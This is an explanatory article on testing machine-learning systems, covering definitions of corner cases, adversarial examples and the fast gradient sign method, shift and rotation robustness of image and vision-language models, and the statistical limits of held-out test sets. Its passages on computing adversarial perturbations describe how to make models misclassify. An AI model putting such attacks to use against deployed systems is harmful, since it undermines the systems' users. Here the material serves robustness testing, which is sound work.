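# Generating Test Data for AI Systems: Why Corner Cases Must Be Tested Alongside Major Functions

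## What does the argument for corner-case testing say?

Software testing is the search for differences between what a program does and what it should do. To test a hand-written program, engineers choose some inputs, run the program on them and compare the results with the expected ones. Programs that learn from data are harder to test because a training procedure derives their rules for turning inputs into outputs from examples, rather than a programmer writing them down. Most software engineering research on this problem is recent. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, found 144 papers up to June 2019, 85% of them from 2016 or later.

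Developers usually judge a learned program by its score on examples held out from its training data. Many researchers in this field argue that this score is not enough, and that testers should also generate new inputs that cover "corner cases", unusual situations that a system's builders find hard to foresee. The recommendation is plausible, but the usual argument for it skips necessary steps, and the meaning of "corner case" varies between papers.

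### A digit classifier and its test set

One example is a program that recognises handwritten digits. The standard dataset for this is MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each image is labelled with the digit from 0 to 9 that it is supposed to show. Developers train the program on 60,000 of the images and keep the other 10,000 out of training as the held-out test set.

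Training produces a model, in this case a neural network, which consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights. One common function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero, so a neuron with inputs 0 and 1, weights −1 and 1 and a constant of zero outputs 1. The last layer outputs a confidence value for each of the ten digits, and the model's answer is the digit with the highest value. In symbols, if yᵢ is the confidence that input x belongs to label i, the answer is C(x) = arg maxᵢ yᵢ.

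Accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's answer matches the label. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) worked with several small digit-recognition networks in their paper on *DeepXplore*, an early tool for testing neural networks. One with 52 neurons reached 98.33% accuracy and one with 268 neurons reached 98.96%, or 167 and 104 errors on the 10,000 held-out images. A developer wants to know the error rate over all valid inputs, including those nobody has collected. The held-out score estimates that rate only as well as the held-out images represent all valid inputs.

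Each image corresponds to a point in a space of 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. The model divides this space into regions, one or more for each digit. The decision boundary is the surface where the predicted label changes, and a near-boundary input is one that a small change would move across it.

A test needs both an input and an oracle, which is whatever tells the tester what the right output is. For a held-out MNIST image, the oracle is the label. In their 2020 survey, *Testing Artificial Intelligence System Towards Safety and Robustness*, Wu, Dong and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with generating training data, test data and an oracle for each test. The model is then trained and run on the test data, and each output is compared with its oracle. A mismatch counts as an error. The developers then repair the system and test it again, in case the repair has introduced new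 mistakes.

When a tester creates a new image, it has no label giving the correct answer. Labeling every new image by hand is slow, and for some tasks even experts struggle to do it. One of two common substitutes is a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a known way. If a tester slightly darkens a photograph of a 7, the answer should remain 7, and the tester can check that it hasn't changed without knowing what the picture shows. The rule doesn't hold for every change, since a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. For a network that steers a car, fog or lower contrast should not change the steering angle. *ExtendAIST*, a 2020 framework for testing systems with AI components, accepts small deviations from that rule because a slight difference in angle does not affect how the car drives.

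The other substitute is differential testing, in which the tester gives one input to several systems built for the same task and treats disagreement as a sign of error. If two digit-recognition networks answer 7 and another answers 1, at least one of them is wrong. The tester can't detect a mistake this way if all the systems make it.

### The argument in the 2020 survey

Wu and colleagues reviewed 72 publications from 2009 to 2019. Their case for generating test data takes up only a few sentences before a catalogue of techniques, and it runs roughly as follows:

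1. Developers train models on common datasets, and they test those models on the test data that come with the same datasets.
2. An AI system "may output different labels for inputs with high similarity".
3. It is therefore indispensable to generate test data that cover "not only major function behaviors but also corner-case behaviors".

Major function behaviour is, loosely, what a model does on inputs similar to most of its training data. For the digit network, these inputs are legible digits in common styles.

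Wu and colleagues conclude from the shared dataset only that training and testing are both "data-driven". They do not explain why sharing a dataset matters, but presumably the reason is that a gap in it is a gap in both the training data and the test data. If no contributor to MNIST had written a 7 with a bar through the stem, a model could not learn from barred sevens, and testing would not reveal whether it misread them. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that test data usually do not fully represent future data, so they recommend further testing after deployment.

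When a classifier gives two similar inputs different labels, it is at fault only if the right label is the same for both. Someone who gradually closes the top of a 4 will at some point have drawn a 9, and a perfect classifier would change its answer somewhere along the way. Any classifier that uses more than one label on inputs that vary smoothly has a boundary, with pairs of similar inputs on either side of it. Wu and colleagues build the condition for a fault into their definition of an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly, by calculation, so that the model gets it wrong. They require that x′ lies very close to x, C(x) is correct, and C(x′) differs from C(x). The definition still assumes that the small change has not altered the true label.

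Both halves of the argument go back to earlier work. In 2017, Pei and colleagues objected to randomly splitting one dataset into training and test sets, because the test set may exercise only a small subset of the rules a network has learned. In their best-known example, a driving network correctly turned left on one road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same scene.

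The same paper opens with two real crashes. A Google car hit a bus that it had predicted would yield, and a Tesla on autopilot hit a white trailer against a bright sky. Pei and colleagues state that neither company's test set contained such cases, but they cite only reports of the crashes and no source on what the companies had tested. *DeepXplore* treats these crashes, which illustrate unusual circumstances, as the same problem as the darkened road, which illustrates sensitivity to a trivial change.

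The terms in the survey's conclusion come from *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018), a set of measures for how thoroughly tests exercise a network. Ma and colleagues divide a network's behaviour into major function behaviour and corner-case behaviour, and say that errors can occur in either. The division depends on whether neurons produce values that they also produced on the training data. Wu and colleagues use these terms when they review the measures, and again in the argument for generating data, without defining them again there. A reader who reads only that argument would probably take "corner-case behaviors" to mean behaviour in rare situations.

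### Four meanings of "corner case"

*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht et al., 2021) is a survey of safety methods for neural networks by authors from research institutes and the car industry. It reports that some authors use "corner case" to mean erroneous behaviour, while others use it to mean rare combinations of input values. The term has at least two other uses.

In the sense closest to ordinary engineering usage, a corner case is a rare input, one that seldom or never occurs in the training and test data. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) formally defines it as a newly observed input x with label y whose probability under the training data is close to zero, P(x, y) ≈ 0. The paper distinguishes new content in a familiar-looking scene, such as an unknown object on the road, from a familiar scene under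 new conditions, such as fog. Corner cases can therefore disappear as the training data changes. For example, fog no longer qualifies once developers add foggy images.

The formula is hard to apply directly. Taken literally, a finite collection of images gives probability zero to every image outside it, so almost any new photograph would be a corner case. Schmidt and colleagues therefore have to estimate how dense the training data are around a new image, for instance from its distance to the nearest training examples in the network's internal representation. An image's estimated rarity then depends partly on how distance is measured.

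Other papers in this camp define corner cases more loosely. *A-Eye* (2022) describes corner cases in machine learning as situations or objects outside the training data. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) counts data that are infrequent or that represent a critical situation, so a dangerous situation can qualify even if it is quite common. How rare a case must be also depends on the application. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022), a review that researchers carried out with practitioners at the camera maker Axis Communications, treats a person moving strangely to avoid detection as a vital case for a security product. For software that only counts people, the reviewers thought a broader definition might be more useful, one that includes situations that are under-represented in the data but not very rare.

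*DeepGauge* uses "corner case" in another sense, to mean an out-of-range input. Ma and colleagues record the lowest and highest value that each neuron produces on the training data. An input falls in the corner-case region if it pushes at least one neuron outside its recorded range. They intended this as a stand-in for rarity, since working out the full distribution of every neuron's values would take too much computation. It is a rough stand-in, because ordinary handwriting can also push a neuron outside its range. On the smallest digit network, the ordinary MNIST test images alone reached 43.3% of the out-of-range regions (each neuron has two, one above its range and one below). On two larger digit networks, they reached about 9%.

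In a third usage, a corner case is an input near the classification boundary. *Corner case data description and detection* (2021) puts such inputs, for which a perturbation below a fixed size can change the output, in the same set as inputs the model already gets wrong. The two kinds differ, since an image near the boundary can still be classified correctly.

The remaining sense of "corner case" is a misclassified input or, more broadly, any input on which the system behaves incorrectly. Houben and colleagues adopt this sense for their project and add that rarity "does not necessarily characterize corner cases". Testing tools also tend to count corner cases this way, though they sometimes describe them differently. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) studies fuzzing, a technique that repeatedly alters existing inputs in search of failures. Its introduction describes corner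 cases as "rare inputs residing in low-probability regions of the input space". However, its procedure applies changes such as fog, blur or different lighting to correctly classified test images, and counts the result as a corner case if the network misclassifies it. The procedure doesn't check whether the altered image is rare, so a total of corner cases from such a tool is a count of errors.

The examples below are invented, including the network's responses. They concern a digit network whose training images include no barred sevens and no digits in reversed colours. Each row shows that a combination is possible, but not how often it occurs.

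| Input | Rare in the data | Out of range | Near-boundary | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A barred 7, confidently classified as 7 | Yes | No | No | No |
| An ordinary 2 in slightly thick strokes that pushes one neuron just above its training maximum | No | Yes | No | No |
| A common style of 4 with a nearly closed top, classified as 4, with 9 a close second | No | No | Yes | No |
| An ordinary 5, confidently classified as 6 | No | No | No | Yes |
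| A 3 in reversed colours, confidently classified as 8 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An adversarial 7 that looks normal to a person, classified as 3 by a small margin | Depends on the measure | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows that rarity is hard to judge for adversarial examples. A person sees the image as another 7, but its exact pattern of pixel changes may resemble nothing in the dataset.

Rarity depends on the data and on how one measures distance. The other three properties in the table depend on both the input and the particular model, so retraining can change them even when the image stays the same. It seems best to reserve "corner case" for rare inputs and give the others their own names.

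### The missing premise about rare situations

The survey's argument looks sound as a case for testing small variations of ordinary inputs. Suppose the digit network classifies a typical 7 correctly but classifies a slightly darker copy of it as a 1. A tester then has good reason to try small variations of other ordinary digits, because a model that is right on one image may be wrong on a nearly identical one. Testing on the held-out set alone is unlikely to reveal such errors, because the set is a sample of separate images and seldom contains two nearly identical copies of the same digit.

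The darker 7 is very little evidence of how a network handles barred sevens. A network might be erratic when common digits change slightly but handle an unfamiliar style well, if the familiar part of the shape is enough to identify it, or it might be stable under those slight changes and fail on every barred seven. "Similar inputs may receive different labels" is compatible with both cases, so it does not by itself justify testing rare situations.

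The conclusion also doesn't follow if "major function" and "corner case" are used as *DeepGauge* defines them, because two similar images can receive different labels while every neuron stays within its training range. Ma and colleagues generated adversarial digits with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a very small change that makes the network err, and added them to the ordinary test images. On a network of 148 neurons, this raised the share of out-of-range regions reached only from 9.1% to 10.5%. A different attack, JSMA, raised it to 16.2%, so the result depends on the method. The figures also count only newly reached regions, and an adversarial digit could well lie in a region that ordinary digits had already reached. Still, they suggest that a network can fail on a slightly changed image without reaching many new out-of-range regions.

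If corner cases are just inputs that the model misclassifies, the conclusion that they must be tested is true but not very informative. Testers already want such inputs in their tests, but they need to know where to look for them.

The case for testing rare inputs needs a separate premise, most obviously that models are less reliable where their training data are thin. In *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019) write that machine learning systems are generally known to lack robustness if, for example, the training data rarely or never covered critical situations. They offer this as background to a method for detecting such situations in video. Houben and colleagues are more guarded and write only that rare input data "might have the potential of challenging the AI functionality". The premise is plausible, but it is an empirical claim whose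 strength could differ between tasks and models. It matters when one dataset is split randomly into training and test data, because inputs that are rare in the training data are then about as rare in the test data, and the test includes few of the cases where the model may be less reliable.

How much effort rare inputs deserve depends on more than the error rate on them, even when that rate is high. If barred sevens made up one image in 10,000 and the network failed on all of them, they would add 0.01 percentage points to its error rate. The better of the two digit networks above already gets 1.04% of images wrong. Failures this rare hardly matter for sorting post, but they matter a great deal for a car that meets a white trailer under a bright sky, because a single failure can do serious harm. A full argument for testing rare situations therefore also has to cover the harm that failures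 cause, or how often the situations occur in use rather than in the dataset.

The distinction affects which tests to generate. Wu and colleagues describe five families of techniques, three of which start from an existing input and make a related one: adversarial examples, metamorphic transformations, and concolic testing, which searches for new inputs within a set distance of old ones. These suit the argument about neighbours. Generative adversarial networks learn to imitate the training data, so without further steering they would probably produce mostly ordinary inputs. Only the synthesis approach is designed to compose new scenes, by choosing a road background, the cars on it and settings such as brightness, so it is the most natural way to produce unusual combinations. The categories can overlap, since adding fog to a familiar road is a metamorphic transformation that also produces a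 rare input if the training data come from clear days.

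## Why do models label nearly identical inputs differently?

A good deal of evidence, at least for images, supports the survey's second premise that an AI system may give different labels to very similar inputs. The mechanism is easiest to see in a classifier much simpler than a neural network.

### A worked example with 784 pixels

Take a linear classifier that has to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST images, with each of the 784 pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant:

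s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b

The model labels an image 7 if its score s is above zero and 3 if it is below. Suppose each weight is either 0.05 or -0.05, with some of each, and a particular image of a 7 scores 0.7.

Now change every pixel by 0.02, which is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Darken the pixels with positive weights and brighten those with negative weights, so that every change lowers the score. Each pixel contributes only 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, but there are 784 of them, so the score falls by 0.784, to −0.084. The answer is now 3, although a person would hardly notice a difference. (The sum ignores the fact that a pixel already at 0 can't get darker. Real MNIST images are mostly background, so they would need a somewhat larger step.)

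If the tester instead picks each pixel's direction by tossing a coin, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum is typically about 0.001 × √784 = 0.028 in size, so the score stays close to 0.7. To change the label, at least 743 of the 784 tosses would have to move the score toward a different label, which has a probability far below one in 10¹⁰⁰. A tester could try a billion random changes of this size and almost certainly get the answer 7 every time.

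Both changes move the image the same distance in the input space. The image is therefore a near-boundary input, but random sampling around it does not reveal this. To find the error, the tester has to calculate the direction.

The gap between the effects of the aligned and random changes grows with the number of pixel values. If n is that number, m the average size of a weight and ε the change to each value, the aligned change shifts the score by ε·m·n, and the random change in this example shifts it by roughly ε·m·√n. The ratio is about √n, which is 28 for an MNIST digit and about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph with three values per pixel.

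### The same effect in deep networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported the effect in deep networks and introduced the term "adversarial examples". For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that makes the network label x + r as l while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. In a digit network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each, changes with a root mean square of 0.065 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is a larger change, caused no errors on that network, and noise of 0.3 caused 4.3%. The network still labeled about half of the images correctly at a standard deviation of 1, when a person could hardly read the digits.

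This search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y is the right label, and J is the cost, a number that grows as the network's confidence in the right label falls. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, how fast the cost rises as that pixel gets brighter. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Backpropagation, the procedure also used in training, computes the gradient. For a linear classifier with two labels, the formula gives exactly the change in the worked example.

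Goodfellow's team tested that case on real digits. A linear classifier for 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% after a step of ε = 0.25. A deeper network for all ten digits got 89.4% wrong at the same step size, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A step of 0.25 is easily visible, but the team argues that it's fair for MNIST because the pixels are close to pure black or white and people can still read the altered digits. For a network trained on photographs, they show an example in which a step of 0.007 is enough to change the label.

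Szegedy and colleagues place these inputs in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds. But when Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit further and further along the calculated direction, the wrong label held over a wide range of step sizes. The regions of error can therefore be large, although the directions that lead to them are rare.

### Why training produces such classifiers

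Goodfellow argues that this happens because deep networks behave too much like linear classifiers. ReLU, for example, is linear on either side of zero, and designers prefer such functions because they make networks easier to train. Two results support this view. A one-step attack based on a straight-line approximation succeeds, and when a simple linear classifier and a deep network both mislabeled an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

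*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides evidence against the linear explanation. It examined how often a network switches from one linear piece to another between an image and its adversarial copy. The two usually lay on different pieces, and the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in random ones. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the explanation. The results do seem to rule out the strict version, in which the network is a single linear function around each image. But the effect only requires the small contributions to keep adding up, which could still happen across many short linear pieces if they push the score the same way.

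High dimension also contributes to these errors, since the worked example depends on having more than ten pixels, but it doesn't make them inevitable. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with a hidden layer and enough neurons can represent a function that stays constant around each training image and still separates the labels. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for staying constant in this way.

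Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, ask what ordinary training does reward. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is at least some positive ρ. It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst permitted small change δ to each image:

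E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature can be useful without being robust. For example, a faint texture might occur slightly more often in photographs of cats than of dogs. A classifier trained only for accuracy can improve its predictions by using it, but a tiny change to the pixels can make the texture indicate the wrong animal.

To test whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas's team used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They altered each training image very slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a randomly chosen label, then recorded that label as the correct one. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test set. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a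 network trained on the normal data.

In a harder version, they chose the new label by a fixed rule. For example, all the dogs might be labeled as cats. The visible shapes were then consistently matched with the wrong label, so a network that relied on them alone would have done very badly on the real test set, but the new network scored 43.7%. It's hard to see how it could have done so unless the tiny alterations carried real information about the categories.

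This shows that predictive but fragile patterns cause at least some adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show they cause all of them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that exploit such patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. The patterns also may not be entirely meaningless to people. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), researchers averaged the alterations computed for many networks, and recognisable shapes emerged, including a frog.

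If networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile patterns, one altered image should often fool several of them. Szegedy and colleagues found that 20.3% of the examples they built to fool the 200-neuron network also fooled a network with 100 neurons per layer, while larger random noise never fooled the second network. Differential testing can miss errors that networks share.

### Shifts, rotations and other ordinary changes

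Adversarial examples alone are little evidence of how a model performs in everyday use, because precisely calculated pixel patterns don't occur by accident. But cameras do move and tilt. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each image they tried a single random change, the worst of ten random changes, and the worst on a grid of 775 combinations of angle and shift. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks.

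| Dataset | No change | One random change | Worst of ten | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

A 30-degree rotation isn't tiny, though it leaves most objects easy to recognise. Shifting and rotating also cut off the edges of a picture, so the team repeated the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view. Worst-case accuracy stayed low, at 6.6% and 15.4% respectively.

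Random search works for shifts and rotations, although it had almost no chance of working in the worked example. A tester who changes every pixel separately must choose 784 values, but a shift and a rotation involve only three numbers, so a few random tries cover a good part of the range. Following the gradient did worse than ten random tries because the search got stuck, and it only lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 62.7%. The choice between following the gradient and searching at random therefore depends on the kind of change.

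Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested much smaller changes and did not search for bad cases. They applied one fixed one-pixel transformation to 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and counted how often the top label changed in six networks. The rate depended heavily on the set-up. When they cut a square out of the photograph, as developers do in training, and moved the square by one pixel, the label changed in 5% to 14% of cases for the three kinds of network they tabulated. When they shrank the photograph, pasted it onto a black background and moved it by one pixel, the rate reached up to 29%.

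Azulay and Weiss give two reasons why shifting a picture slightly can change its label. The first is that image networks save computation by keeping only some positions from one layer to the next. If a layer keeps every second position, a neuron that reacts only when an ear is exactly in the centre of its view may react to an ear on an even pixel and miss the same ear on an odd one. In one of the networks, these reductions multiply to a factor of 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is certain to leave the result unchanged. The second reason is that, although training includes many shifted versions of each picture, Azulay and Weiss argue that networks learn to ignore shifts only for pictures similar to the training photographs.

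The second cause provides modest evidence for the premise missing from the survey's argument, that models are less reliable where training data are thin. These networks were less stable on a small picture against a black background, which is unusual for them, but shrinking a picture also removes detail and makes one pixel a larger share of the object.

### How far the weakness has shrunk

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested older and newer networks with the same protocol, so the networks can be compared fairly directly. They moved the crop of an ImageNet photograph by one pixel, as if the camera had turned slightly. The first column of figures below gives the share of cases in which a random one-pixel shift changed the label, and the second gives the share of images for which at least one such shift did. For the last column, they used the network's internal description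 of an image to find the most similar of 1,300 pictures in the same category, and recorded how often some one-pixel shift changed which picture was found.

| Network | Label changed, random shift | Label changed, worst shift | Most similar picture changed, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 34.4% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |

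The best newer networks change labels less than half as often as ResNet-50, the oldest design in the table, but OpenCLIP, which was trained on about two billion images, did no better than ResNet-50. The last column is a strict measure, because among 1,300 pictures of one category the two closest may be nearly tied. It still matters to developers who build other applications on these internal descriptions. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large image models from OpenAI and Meta in this way. The models were generally unstable under common edits such as compression and brightness changes, and applications that rely on these models lost accuracy.

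Models have improved less against calculated changes, except when developers train specifically for them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, reports that AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, pushes nearly all models without such training below 10% accuracy. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, helps a good deal. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that one ImageNet network trained this way scored 79.1% on unaltered photographs and 53.1% under AutoAttack, a loss of about a third of its correct answers. The attack changed each pixel by at most 4/255, slightly less than the 0.02 in the worked example.

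Many current systems are vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) measured how often small changes to the picture change the answer. In one example, a model correctly answered yes when asked whether a photograph showed two monarch butterflies, but answered no after the photograph was shifted by two pixels. On 560 images, shifts of up to 16 pixels changed 8% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 7% of those from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. At least one shift changed the answer for 19% of the images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini. The questions came from a benchmark designed to be difficult for such models, so the rates on everyday questions may be lower.

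More recent studies still find the problem. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found on another benchmark that small shifts, or padding and cropping, changed the answer for 16% to 17% of images. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) tested questions that require several steps of reasoning and found that slight changes in exposure altered 9.6% of GPT-5.5's final answers and 21.7% of those from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. These studies use different questions and image changes, so they can't establish a trend. A model that chooses its words partly at random will also give some different answers when run twice on the same picture, and only the excess over that rate counts as sensitivity to the change. Size seems to help, as *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) reports that larger models were consistently more stable than smaller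 ones of the same design.

A changed answer isn't always a new mistake. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tested models that find the right item on a computer screen. Changing the screens' visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions (14.9%), but 378 went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right, so the change in accuracy was indistinguishable from zero. A developer who compared only the two accuracy scores would have concluded that style made no difference. Flips can also point to questions on which a model is unreliable anyway. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that one open model was 88% accurate on the questions where no change to the picture altered its answer, compared with 79% overall.

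### When the label should change

All of these measurements assume that the right answer stays the same. Rosenfeld's team checked this for rotations, since turning a picture can change the correct answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?" but not to a question about the colour of a suit. They had another AI model sort the questions into these two groups. Answers changed more often for questions where rotation can matter, but a considerable number also changed for questions where it should not.

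A short bar at the top turns the digit 1 into a 7. If the bar covers 16 pixels and changes each from 0 to 1, the image moves a distance of √16 = 4 in the input space. The adversarial change in the worked example covers a distance of only 0.56, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 covers about 8.4. Only the bar changes the true label, even though the noise covers a greater distance. A tester therefore can't tell from pixel distance alone whether two images should share a label. Small rotations show the same problem, because they look minor to a person but change many pixels by a large amount.

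A model can also fail by giving the same answer when the right one has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define the two kinds of failure side by side. Let D(x) be the classifier's answer and o(x) the oracle's, for example that of a person, and let x* be the altered image. When the classifier is too sensitive, the right label stays the same and the answer changes:

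o(x*) = o(x), but D(x*) ≠ D(x)

When it is too invariant, the reverse happens:

o(x*) ≠ o(x), but D(x*) = D(x)

To look for cases of the second kind, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that they could run backwards, from its final values to the image. Some of these values are the scores for the labels, and the rest don't affect the network's answer. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining values from a second image and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image but received exactly the same scores as the first. This worked on both MNIST and ImageNet, so a picture could show almost anything without affecting the answer. They obtained similar results on a standard network by searching for matching scores, which suggests that the reversible design didn't cause the effect.

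The experiment shows that a network can reach competitive accuracy while ignoring most of what a person would use to recognise an object. The researchers attribute this to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to separate the labels but not for using the rest. The pictures are artificial, and the experiment doesn't measure how often a network overlooks something important in ordinary use.

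Reducing one kind of failure can make the other worse. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more likely than ordinary ones to miss changes that alter the correct label. This would be expected if the training requires the same label for every image within a fixed distance of the original, and that distance is large enough to include the bar that turns a 1 into a 7.

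Tests that only require the answer to stay the same can't detect excessive invariance, because a program that answers 7 to every image would pass all of them. A tester also needs pairs of images in which a small change should produce a different answer, such as a 1 with and without the bar. Someone has to establish the right label for each image in those pairs.

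## Why does a held-out test set miss such failures?

A held-out test set does one thing very well. Suppose that developers draw test images at random from the source that will supply the model's future inputs, and that they don't use those images to build or choose the model. The error rate on the test images is then an unbiased estimate of the average error rate on that source, meaning that it has no systematic tendency to come out too high or too low. With n test images and a true error rate p, the typical size of the chance deviation (the standard error) is

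√( p(1 − p) / n )

For 10,000 test images and an error rate of 1%, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points. A developer who measures 99% accuracy can therefore be fairly sure that the true figure lies between about 98.8% and 99.2%. Someone who only wants to know this average doesn't need to generate new tests.

The guarantee fails if the test images aren't independent of the training images. *More slices, less truth*, a study of how to divide magnetic resonance images into training and test sets, reports that papers that split the images at random usually claim more than 95% accuracy. Papers that keep each patient's images on one side of the split report 60% to 90%. Neighbouring images from one patient look alike, so a random split partly tests whether the network has seen the patient before.

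Even when the guarantee holds, it covers an average over one source, and some serious failures barely affect that average.

### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose a digit network makes a particularly harmful mistake on one input in 20,000. The chance that a random test image doesn't trigger it is 1 − 1/20,000, so the chance that none of 10,000 images does is

(1 − 1/20,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

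The developers would therefore have a 61% chance of not seeing the failure before release. If the network then read a million digits a day, it would make this mistake about 50 times a day. The mistake adds only 0.005 percentage points to the average error. Even if the test set contained one such case, it would be one of about 100 errors for a network with 99% accuracy, and a developer who looked only at the score wouldn't notice it.

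A clean test result also leaves room for failures. Suppose a tester runs n random tests and sees no failure of a certain kind. The usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies use it for side effects that never occurred in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups of patients. The table applies the rule to a model that handles a million inputs a day.

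| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

To show that a failure occurs less than once in a million inputs, a tester needs about three million tests without a failure, or 300 times the size of the MNIST test set. If one test fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million. Someone also has to label every input.

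Many current benchmarks are far smaller. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested language models on 58 scenarios that required them to apply the exceptions in a construction insurance policy. In March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed two, but in April it got all 58 right, as did two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 58 items is compatible with an error rate as high as about 5%. That limit assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of real cases, which they usually aren't in a benchmark of this kind.

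Testers can learn more from a small test by estimating how likely each query is to cause a failure, instead of only recording whether it did. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each query will produce a harmful answer. This probability can be above zero even if the model answered safely when tested, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method presumably works only if the later queries resemble the tested ones.

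### Groups hidden in the average

A failure can also be rare overall but common within a small group. Suppose that ten of the 10,000 test images are barred sevens and the network misreads all ten. These errors lower accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, the same as the standard error above. A developer who sees only the score couldn't distinguish this network from one that reads every barred seven correctly but did slightly worse on the other images by chance.

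Scoring the barred sevens separately would reveal the problem, but a good result on such a small group would be weak evidence that the network reads them reliably. A network that misreads a quarter of barred sevens still has about a 6% chance of getting ten out of ten right.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that averages can hide failures in much larger groups. One network they studied was built to detect pneumothorax, or air around the lung, on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the probability that it gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one, was 0.87 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

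A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then scored the two groups separately and found an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The network seems to have relied partly on signs of treatment, so it did worse on untreated patients, whose condition can be life-threatening and who have the most to gain from a diagnosis.

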